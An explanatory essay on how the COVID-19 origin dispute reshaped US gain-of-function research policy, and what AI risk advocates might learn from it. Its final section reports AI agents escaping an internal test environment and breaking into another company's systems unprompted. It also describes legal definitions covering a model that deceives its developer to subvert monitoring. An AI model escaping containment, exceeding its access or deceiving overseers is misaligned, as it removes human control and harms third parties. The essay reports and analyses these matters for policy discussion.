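# Lessons from the COVID lab-leak dispute for AI risk advocacy

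## How did the origin of COVID-19 become a partisan question?

Nobody has established where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. Since early 2020, scientists, intelligence agencies and governments have disagreed over whether it reached people from an animal or through a research accident in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recognised the first cases. In the United States, an older and more technical debate about whether some virus experiments are too dangerous to carry out became part of this dispute, and became partisan with it. An executive order restricted such work in May 2025, and a federal funding ban followed in July 2026.

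People concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence study the dispute over COVID-19's origin because their position resembles that of the scientists who had warned about virus research for years. Both groups argue that work in their own field could end in catastrophe, and both need governments to act on that argument whichever party holds power. Most direct comparisons between the two cases are opinion pieces and forum posts, so much of the evidence has to come from the history itself.

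### The research and the two hypotheses

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger traits. Most are benign and uncontroversial, according to the New Atlantis essay *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. In policy debates, the term refers more narrowly to experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Defenders of this work say it helps them anticipate pandemics and prepare vaccines. Critics, many of them microbiologists and biosafety experts, say a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. The dispute flared in 2012, when two teams with American government funding published experiments on bird flu, but it stayed mostly in scholarly journals and government offices.

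The natural-origin hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from animals outside any laboratory, either directly from bats or through another species. The lab-leak hypothesis is that it first reached people through a research-related accident. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023), or ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counts accidents during field sampling as research-related, as well as those inside a research building.

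A lab leak could have started with a laboratory worker catching either a wild virus collected for study or a virus that scientists had altered. Signs that nobody engineered the virus count against the second possibility but barely affect the first. Neither possibility requires the virus to have been developed as a weapon, an idea that every US intelligence agency rejects.

### The first eighteen months

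On 19 February 2020, less than two months after China reported the outbreak, *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 scientists who insisted that the virus had a natural origin and condemned other explanations as conspiracy theories. A 2021 article in InSight+, an Australian medical news site, examined the letter's history. Peter Daszak, who reportedly wrote the first draft, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. One signatory, the microbiologist Stanley Perlman, later said that the letter was mainly about whether the virus had been engineered, and that the escape of an unaltered virus was harder to rule in or out. The letter does not make this distinction. Another signatory, Charles Calisher, thought the phrase about conspiracy theories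 was over the top.

A month later five scientists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They argued from the genome that nobody had deliberately built the virus, and added that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In 2023 a Republican-led House inquiry released private messages from early February 2020 in which some of the scientists had treated a laboratory accident as a serious possibility. They replied that they had dropped their initial suspicion as they examined more data. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) says instead that Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, prompted the paper in order to push the idea of a natural origin.

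Changing one's mind over a few weeks is not evidence of bad faith. The sentence about every laboratory scenario is harder to defend, because the genetic argument was about engineering and gave little reason to rule out the escape of a natural virus that a laboratory had collected. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who wanted both hypotheses examined, complained to InSight+ that colleagues had seized on natural spillover despite "an amazing absence of data".

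The question became partisan in the spring of 2020. Nikolai Petrovsky, an Australian vaccine researcher, had a paper ready that left both a natural and a laboratory origin open. While his group was deciding where to publish it, President Trump announced that he had reason to believe the virus came out of a Chinese laboratory. Petrovsky says much of the left-wing press then decided to portray the whole idea as a conspiracy theory. The preprint server bioRxiv rejected the paper. Most of the reporters who called him worked for right-wing outlets, and he had to stop some of them from presenting his findings as proof that someone had manufactured the virus.

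The reluctance to discuss a lab origin also had causes other than partisanship. In January 2020 another group posted a preprint claiming an "uncanny similarity" between the new virus and HIV, then withdrew it within days. After that, bioRxiv's managers left all papers alleging a human-made origin to peer-reviewed journals. Attacks on Asian Americans were also increasing, and Jamie Metzl of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recalled that many scientists and reporters grew cautious about saying anything that might justify Trump's talk of a "Chinese virus". People with reasonable questions therefore kept quiet or found their audience mainly on the right, which made the questions look more partisan than they were. When Relman published an article asking for a proper investigation, one of the first media calls he received was from Laura Ingraham of Fox News, whose interview request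 he declined.

Social media companies wrote the prevailing view into their rules. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, the same month President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on both hypotheses. The rule did not cover claims that a virus collected from nature had escaped from a lab, but its reversal gave people who had suspected suppression a concrete example to cite.

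China's government withheld the information most likely to settle the matter. A team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan early in 2021 under close official supervision and concluded that a leak was too unlikely to need further study. The WHO's director general soon backed away from that conclusion and said all hypotheses remained open. The Wuhan institute had also initially failed to disclose eight SARS-like coronaviruses from the mine where its researchers had found one of the closest known relatives of the pandemic virus. This secrecy is weaker evidence for a leak than it looks, because officials would have had reasons to hide either a laboratory accident or a failure to police the wildlife trade.

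### What the intelligence agencies concluded

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on where the virus came from. In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published their positions. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, and four agencies thought the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. In 2021, those favouring this view had held it with only low confidence. The Department of Energy, with low confidence, and the FBI, with moderate confidence, favoured a laboratory-associated incident, for different reasons. The CIA and one other agency could not decide. Almost all the agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered.

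In January 2025, the CIA changed its assessment and said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It still considered both plausible. Low confidence means that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* attributes the change to a new analysis of existing intelligence. Officials had carried out the review under Biden, and Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released the result two days after taking office.

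Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to judge where the virus came from, because they relied on much the same incomplete evidence and their conclusions are not independent. The ODNI attributed their disagreement largely to differences in how analysts weigh intelligence reports against scientific papers and how they treat the gaps in both.

### The state of the evidence

The circumstantial case for a leak starts with the outbreak's location, a city whose virology institute held one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. The virus's nearest known wild relatives live far to the south. The ODNI found that the institute's researchers had worked with SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, the second-lowest of four containment levels, despite warnings, and that some probably took inadequate precautions at least sometimes. It also found no sign that the institute had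 held the pandemic virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. The closest known relatives match the virus's genome by 96 to 97 per cent, and a direct ancestor would need to match by more than 99 per cent.

The White House goes further than this evidence allows. It claims on its page that the virus has a feature "not found in nature", apparently the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. InSight+ reported that such sites occur in some other coronaviruses, though not in the closest known relatives. How this one arose remains unexplained. The White House also cites Wuhan researchers who fell ill in the autumn of 2019. The ODNI concluded that those illnesses support neither hypothesis, because several of the symptoms suggested colds or allergies and doctors had confirmed other diseases in some of the patients.

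The administration also argues that evidence of a natural origin should have surfaced by now. This argument deserves more attention, because nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a blog post whose author leans towards a natural origin, replies that an animal source can go unfound for decades. For SARS, investigators found infected civets within about six months, but they have not pinned down the animal source of Ebola after more than forty years of research. In Wuhan, the authorities killed the market's animals without testing any raccoon dogs, a species that can carry the virus.

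The main evidence for a natural origin is the pattern of early cases. Many clustered around the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals, and raccoon dogs were the most common mammal in the genetic traces from the site. The blog's author argues that if the virus had already been spreading from a laboratory for weeks, clusters of similar size should have appeared elsewhere in the city. Tests on stored blood from some 30,000 people who donated that autumn found no infections. Supporters of the lab-leak theory respond that doctors found cases near the market because they looked hardest there, or that the market merely amplified an outbreak that began somewhere else.

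Expert assessments favour a natural origin but do not rule out a laboratory accident. The WHO's scientific advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover from animals. It said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records it had requested. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. By these estimates, a research accident is less likely than a natural origin but too likely to dismiss as a conspiracy theory. The survey measures professional judgement, however, and adds no evidence about the virus.

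### Wider acceptance and a sharper divide

By 2023 politicians of both parties accepted that a lab leak was worth investigating. Congress easily passed a law requiring the ODNI to declassify its material (The Washington Times, 2023), and Biden signed it. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, ordered the review that led the CIA to change its view.

The parties can move in the same direction and still grow further apart if one of them goes from thinking a leak possible to treating it as proven, and from asking what happened to asking whom to punish. The New Atlantis argued early in 2025 that opinion on the origin had come to follow and signal party identity. Politicians' conduct in 2026 closely fits that description, but it cannot confirm the claim, which is about the public.

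On 18 June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Three years earlier the same office had declined to judge between the hypotheses. In the press release for the records, the office called the Wuhan research "widely viewed as the source" of a leak, and Gabbard accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress.

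The records support much less. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reached that conclusion even though the organisation is a campaign group that has spent years pressing for disclosure about a possible leak. The most substantial item was a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its analysts judged that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus had existed in Wuhan, but they gave equal weight to that scenario, the escape of a natural virus and natural emergence. The emails showed that Fauci briefed officials, who discussed having him review an assessment but decided against it because he would appear to have a conflict of interest.

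Fauci appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July under subpoena from its Republican chairman, Rand Paul, who has long called for Fauci's prosecution. *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026) reported that he declined to answer more than 100 times, invoking the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. He said he was following his lawyers' advice and believed Paul wanted material for a prosecution. His silence is not evidence of where the virus came from. Republicans at the hearing accused him of having lied in earlier testimony, and Democrats called the proceedings a trap. In 2024, a Republican-led House subcommittee had found no evidence linking him to wrongdoing.

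Part of the accusation against Fauci depends on which of two meanings "gain-of-function research" is given. NIH money reached Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance and paid for work on bat coronaviruses. Fauci has maintained that when he denied funding gain-of-function research there, he meant the especially risky experiments that policy defines by that term, while his accusers use a broader sense. Specialists might have settled the definition years earlier, but it became part of a dispute over whether Fauci should go to prison.

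On 6 August the committee voted 8–5 to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress, a straight party-line split according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Anthony Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). The argument over the files continued in November, when a retired CIA officer disputed the ODNI's position that it could release no more of them, according to Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026).

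## What did the dispute do to the oversight of risky virus research?

Federal rules written specifically for risky virus research date from 2012, and before the pandemic neither party was identified with them. A Democratic administration stopped funding the riskiest experiments in 2014, and a Republican one let the funding resume in 2017.

### From bird flu to P3CO

The debate began after two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but did not pass easily between humans. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the government, recommended that journals leave out the details other laboratories would need to repeat the work. Three months later, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice, and both papers came out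 in 2012. Researchers voluntarily halted their H5N1 work until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The government first responded with a March 2012 policy on dual-use research, meaning work that someone could turn to harmful ends. Agencies had to review seven kinds of experiment involving any of fifteen named pathogens and toxins.

A series of accidents in government laboratories in 2014 made assurances about containment harder to believe, though none involved gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October, the Obama White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause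 covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

In January 2017, days before leaving office, the Obama administration published the conditions for ending the pause. That December, under Trump, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted them as the P3CO framework, and funding could resume.

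Under P3CO, the agency considering a grant first decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a panel at HHS, which weighed the risks and benefits and made a nonbinding recommendation. By January 2023, HHS had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. No other federal agency had set up such a process.

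Three proposals in five years could mean that such experiments are rare, or that the screening missed most of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found reasons to doubt the screening. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) said the framework was unclear about how HHS reviewed proposals and had gaps in its coverage. GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks or how many projects involved these pathogens. P3CO did not cover privately funded work, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector carried out a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

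The grant at the centre of the COVID-19 dispute fell outside both the pause and P3CO. NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance's study of bat coronaviruses in 2014. In Wuhan, researchers gave a bat virus called WIV1 spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses. The altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have stopped this experiment. Its defenders reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders. The viruses in the experiment were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic.

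Emails from 2016 show how informal the decision was, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. An ad hoc committee of NIH scientists discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it through. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and not a neutral reader of the emails. But the arrangement was weak whichever side is right about the experiment, because the agency paying for the work also decided whether the rules applied to it.

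### The 2024 policy

The advisory board started work on stricter rules in January 2020, then put the work aside so its members could deal with the pandemic, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times*. By the time the board returned to the subject, COVID-19 had shown that a virus that spreads easily can cause a global disaster even if it kills only a small fraction of the people it infects. The board's draft therefore extended review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

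In May 2024 the Biden White House issued a policy that put dual-use research and research on enhanced pathogens under one oversight system and sent more studies to special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work in Wuhan, and said the final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had sought tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance in many ways, but he was disappointed by how little detail the public would get about risky projects.

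Universities had a year to prepare, with 6 May 2025 as the starting date. On 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292.

### Executive Order 14292

In the order's opening section, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight" and of approving funding for life-science research in China. But NIH had begun funding the Wuhan-linked project under Obama, and P3CO, the policy under which the project was allowed to proceed, dated from Trump's first term.

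The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any country without adequate oversight. Agencies also had to stop funding other life-science research in those places if it could reasonably pose a threat to public health or security. Within the United States, they had to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write that policy.

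Trump also ordered a strategy, due within 180 days, for overseeing research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. It was to include a proposal for legislation wherever existing powers fell short. New grant terms would make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is the legal test used in cases about false claims for federal money. After a violation, a researcher or institution could lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

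Within two days of Trump's order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order allowed agencies to make exceptions to the domestic suspension if they reported them, but NIH's June *Implementation Update* (2025) ruled out requests for exceptions.

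### The suspended grants

By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged 172 more for possible suspension in a letter. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, took these figures from reports in *Science* and other outlets. The group itself counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended.

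Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease that kills more people than any other single infection, and many of these projects studied how the bacterium survives treatment. Scientists studying drug resistance commonly look for the genes that produce it. Twelve of the suspended awards fell under the order's clause on conferring resistance to treatments. Treatment Action Group argued that the studies addressed resistance that already exists, and that some were designed to weaken the organism. The group has a stake in the funding, but its examples show a problem with the definition, since an experiment can produce one of the listed outcomes without involving anything close to a pandemic pathogen.

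Agency staff had tried to make that distinction. NIH's statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, said that they had "inappropriately" judged which projects were really dangerous and cut the list down. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause and left the final decisions to the future policy. That might have been reasonable as a precaution for a few weeks, but the policy took another year.

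### The July 2026 ban

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. NIH announced it on 28 July, the day before Fauci's appearance in the Senate. It bars federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, in the United States or abroad.

Research counts as DGOF if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

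- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's effect against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

It must also be able to cause serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or large losses to agriculture.

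The seven outcomes closely follow the 2012 dual-use policy, under which they triggered a review, and only for fifteen agents. They now define a ban that can apply to any biological agent, so the distinction between a dangerous experiment and a routine one depends mostly on the condition about serious harm. A footnote complicates that condition further by having reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

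Research that only might produce one of the outcomes is "potential DGOF" and can still receive funding after review. The lead scientist must first attest in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might fall into one, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become DGOF research. A single national body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Officials can request a faster review in a declared emergency or for national security.

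The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer. It is more independent than the P3CO arrangement, since one panel serves the whole government, its members' names must be disclosed, and they must not have conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it. The panel may also audit up to 25 per cent of scientists' attestations that their work falls outside the rules. This addresses a weakness of P3CO, which depended on agencies to refer their own projects, though the policy sets no minimum number of audits.

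Scientists whose work unexpectedly turns into DGOF research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The penalties follow the executive order and include loss of eligibility for up to five years. An institution can be held responsible for an employee's violation.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once scientists plan to make such an agent in a laboratory. A group of federal agencies will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, a provision that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) singled out.

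Privately funded research remains mostly outside the policy's control. Institutions that take federal funds for life sciences must report privately funded DGOF research to the government, but the policy only encourages other laboratories to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Trump had asked for a legislative proposal by November 2025, but eight months after that date, the policy left the question to a working group.

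### What has taken effect

News reports gave a simpler timetable than the policy does. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, put implementation in mid-November. That matches the policy's 120-day deadline of 17 November for a list of foreign entities of concern and for guidance to research institutions. The national review body was due earlier, on 18 October. Agencies have until 16 January 2027, 180 days after the policy's date, to issue their own implementation guidance and add the new terms to grants. Institutions have the same period to set up their committees.

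The suspension ordered in May 2025 continues until both the agency guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September. By early December, two deadlines had passed and the government did not appear to have announced the guidance, the list or the review body.

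### The case for the policy and its critics

The administration argues that one standard is better than several overlapping ones. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the older rules as "complex and subjective" and says the new one will restore public trust. The argument has some basis, since the new policy replaces four documents issued between 2012 and 2024.

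Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had cautiously supported the executive order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in 2025, but he doubts that the finished policy has cleared up enough. He said the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The criticism is damaging because he has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade. It also fits the policy's text, in which the difference between banned and permitted research depends on terms such as "substantial risk" that officials have yet to interpret.

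Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. That intention is hard to establish, and the policy expressly permits the development of essential medical countermeasures. The tuberculosis suspensions are better evidence that the policy could have that effect, since scientists may avoid whole topics if they cannot predict how an official will classify them.

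The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had already protested in July 2025 that the suspended work was closely scrutinized. A year later it warned that the new categories were broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to bring other countries up to American standards but told CIDRAP that in the United States the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The society represents the scientists whose work the policy restricts. Its point about existing scrutiny is stronger for ordinary laboratory safety than for pandemic risk, where GAO found the review process inadequate.

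### Which changes needed the partisan turn?

Stricter oversight was coming before the origin of COVID-19 divided the parties. The advisory board had begun its review in January 2020. In March, Congress used its main pandemic relief law to direct GAO to examine P3CO, several weeks before Trump publicly backed the laboratory theory. Even the ban on funding work in China has an earlier basis, since the executive order cites a provision on research in countries of concern that Congress passed in December 2022 and Biden signed.

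The pandemic and suspicion about Wuhan then widened the reforms. Biden's officials responded to both in 2024, which shows that the origin dispute could influence policy without a Republican in the White House. They broadened the system of review but still left most decisions to institutions and funding agencies.

The partisan turn better explains why the president then discarded his predecessor's policy the day before it took effect, blamed him for the problem, and replaced review with prohibition. But it may not be the whole explanation. Treatment Action Group described the tuberculosis suspensions as the latest in a long series of cuts and disruptions to federal research funding. An administration that was suspending grants in many fields might have treated these grants harshly whatever it believed about Wuhan.

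Supporters of the ban can reply that the patient approach had failed. Critics had long complained that successive policies did not stop the most dangerous experiments (Reason, 2025). The reform that began in January 2020 would have taken more than five years to reach laboratories, while the executive order halted funding within weeks. The order also put private research and serious penalties on the agenda, which earlier policies had largely left out.

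The order was much slower to produce a working system of review. Broader reviews would have started in May 2025 under the 2024 policy, but nineteen months later their replacement was still not visibly operating. Projects that might have passed a review stayed paused, along with any that deserved to be stopped. Meanwhile, NIH has been rewriting its general laboratory safety rules in a more conventional way, with regional listening sessions and a draft that its *Request for Comment* (2026) opened to public comment from August to October.

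The ban may also be easy to undo, because it rests on an executive policy that a later president could replace, as Trump replaced Biden's. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would put stronger controls into law. One of them, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a permanent board to review federal funding for high-risk research. A statute would be harder to reverse, but passing one would normally require votes from both parties in the Senate.

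## What should AI developers and advocates learn about openness and trust?

By early 2025, the virologists who had spent more than a decade defending gain-of-function research had lost most of their influence in Washington. In The New Atlantis, M. Anthony Mills argued that they had largely brought this on themselves by keeping the argument among experts. Mills writes about virology and does not himself apply his argument to AI companies and their critics. He mentions AI only in passing, as one of several fields where people have invoked the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists drew up safety rules for genetic engineering.

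### Mills's case for an earlier public debate

His argument has four premises:

1. How much risk a society should accept for the sake of knowledge or protection is a moral and political question. Experts can inform the answer but cannot settle it.
2. Virologists and their critics argued about it mainly inside expert bodies, often as though a better risk-benefit analysis could decide it.
3. Virologists never made a forceful case to the public, and most people did not know that the research existed.
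4. After the pandemic and Trump's re-election, the research had few defenders outside the field, and politicians could sideline the scientists.

Mills concludes that scientists might have won a more durable policy if they had argued in public about which risks were worth taking.

The first premise is the strongest. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk, but a pandemic that began in a laboratory would reach people who had never heard of the experiment. More precise estimates would not have settled how much risk was acceptable, and the experts could not agree on the estimates. At a 2015 workshop, Marc Lipsitch presented his risk calculations, and Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

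The conclusion is harder to support, because one failure cannot show what a different approach would have achieved. Mills concedes that virologists would have had to compromise and would almost surely not have got everything they wanted. Asilomar, which is part of his own history, also fits his conclusion poorly. Critics complain that the scientists there limited public participation to avoid government regulation, yet genetic engineering became ubiquitous. An expert community can apparently keep a debate to itself for decades if no disaster follows. AI companies have little reason to rely on this, because some of them say their own technology could cause a disaster.

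An earlier debate might also have polarized the issue sooner. Climate scientists and vaccine researchers have argued their case in public for decades and still face organized hostility.

An early public debate about AI concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have required leading developers to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for yearly outside audits and keep a way of shutting their systems down. Eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener, Newsom and the eight members of Congress are all Democrats, so the dispute did not divide the parties. Wiener's side still did not win the argument, although his allies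 got a weaker law and a record of warnings they could cite in 2026. California is too heavily Democratic for this dispute to show how a national debate would have gone.

### The rival diagnosis

Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises pseudoscience, blames conspiracy claims and political attacks. Its article endorses a commentary in the *Journal of Virology* by James Alwine and 40 other scientists. They argue that people who promote the lab-leak hypothesis without evidence have exposed virologists to threats, discouraged young researchers from entering the field and encouraged needless restrictions on vaccine research. They cite a survey in which 38 per cent of 510 researchers who had published on COVID-19 reported harassment ranging from insults to threats of violence.

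Those figures show that harassment was common, but they do not measure public trust or isolate the effect of the lab-leak dispute. A second survey, of 1,281 scientists in many fields, found a higher rate of 51 per cent, so researchers evidently face abuse over other subjects too.

The article also uses its central term, "conspiracy theory", too broadly. It says that nobody can rule out a lab leak, but also that the idea has acquired all the features of a conspiracy theory. This puts a scientist who asks to see the Wuhan laboratory's records under the same label as a politician who alleges a bioweapon. The 2020 *Lancet* letter also blurred the distinction between such requests and allegations.

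Mills accepts that partisanship and disinformation played a part, but replies that concern about the safety of pathogen research is not anti-science alarmism. In *More dodging and deflecting*, Simon Wain-Hobson blames virologists more directly, saying they backed dangerous experiments and talked over people who raised the lab-leak hypothesis when they most needed to engage with the public. He wants them to share what they know and do not know, and to accept oversight as part of the funding they depend on. Wain-Hobson is a long-standing critic of these experiments and writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against them.

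Virologists suffered unfair attacks, and they had also done little to win allies beforehand. The gaps that government auditors found in the P3CO review process were real, whatever the motives of the politicians who cited them.

Mills's diagnosis implies that an AI company should explain to the public, before a serious accident, why it is building systems it considers dangerous, and accept that elected governments will decide how much risk is tolerable. The rival diagnosis implies that the company should protect its staff from harassment and answer false accusations quickly. A company can do both, but people are unlikely to believe its denials if it has disclosed little about its failures.

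Under Mills's approach, advocates would argue openly about acceptable risk instead of relying on expert panels and private meetings with officials. Under the rival diagnosis, they should also avoid accusing researchers of malice or a cover-up without evidence. Such accusations can lead to threats against individuals and alienate the people who understand AI systems best.

### "AI lab leaks"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had left an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Two writers with opposite views of virology have since compared such incidents to a virus escaping.

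Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, made the comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He says AI has already had its own version of "lab leaks" and that government should not repeat the mistake of letting experts proceed without adequate safeguards. He asks for mandatory reports of AI incidents, for federal cybersecurity rules that also cover systems used only inside companies, and eventually for a way to "pace" development, in step with China. He opposes a ban of the kind imposed on virus research. (He calls the July 2026 funding policy an executive order, which it is not.)

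Borelli also writes as though a laboratory caused the pandemic. His case for AI reporting does not need that claim, which gives readers who think the virus came from an animal a reason to dismiss his argument. He does not explain who would set the pace of AI progress. OpenAI has similarly written that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", but this is still self-regulation if the company judges its own confidence.

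*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), retells the year's AI incidents as virus escapes from rival laboratories, while an imaginary bystander asks with growing alarm why nobody outside the labs is in charge. Rasmussen is one of Alwine's co-authors and has described receiving threats over the lab-leak dispute. She says virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international rules, whereas AI companies regulate themselves.

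The contrast is fair for everyday laboratory safety, but Rasmussen goes too far when she says virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", since few projects ever reached a P3CO review. She also leaves out the state laws that now apply to AI companies.

Borelli sees virology as a warning about scientists policing themselves, while Rasmussen sees it as an example of proper regulation, but they agree that an AI company should not be the only judge of its own containment failures. These are only two opinion pieces, but their agreement suggests that people can support outside oversight of AI without first agreeing about COVID-19.

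### What companies have to report

State law already requires part of what Borelli wants. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

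The July incident probably fell outside both laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the laws share the same definition, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the incident met all the conditions of the fourth category. Mission Local reported that in August a California emergency official told legislators the incident "did not meet the threshold". New York's shorter reporting deadline applies only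 to incidents that meet the definition.

P3CO had a similar weakness, because it relied on funding agencies to refer their own projects for review. AI developers likewise judge for themselves whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk and must be reported, but outsiders may need the report to make that judgement.

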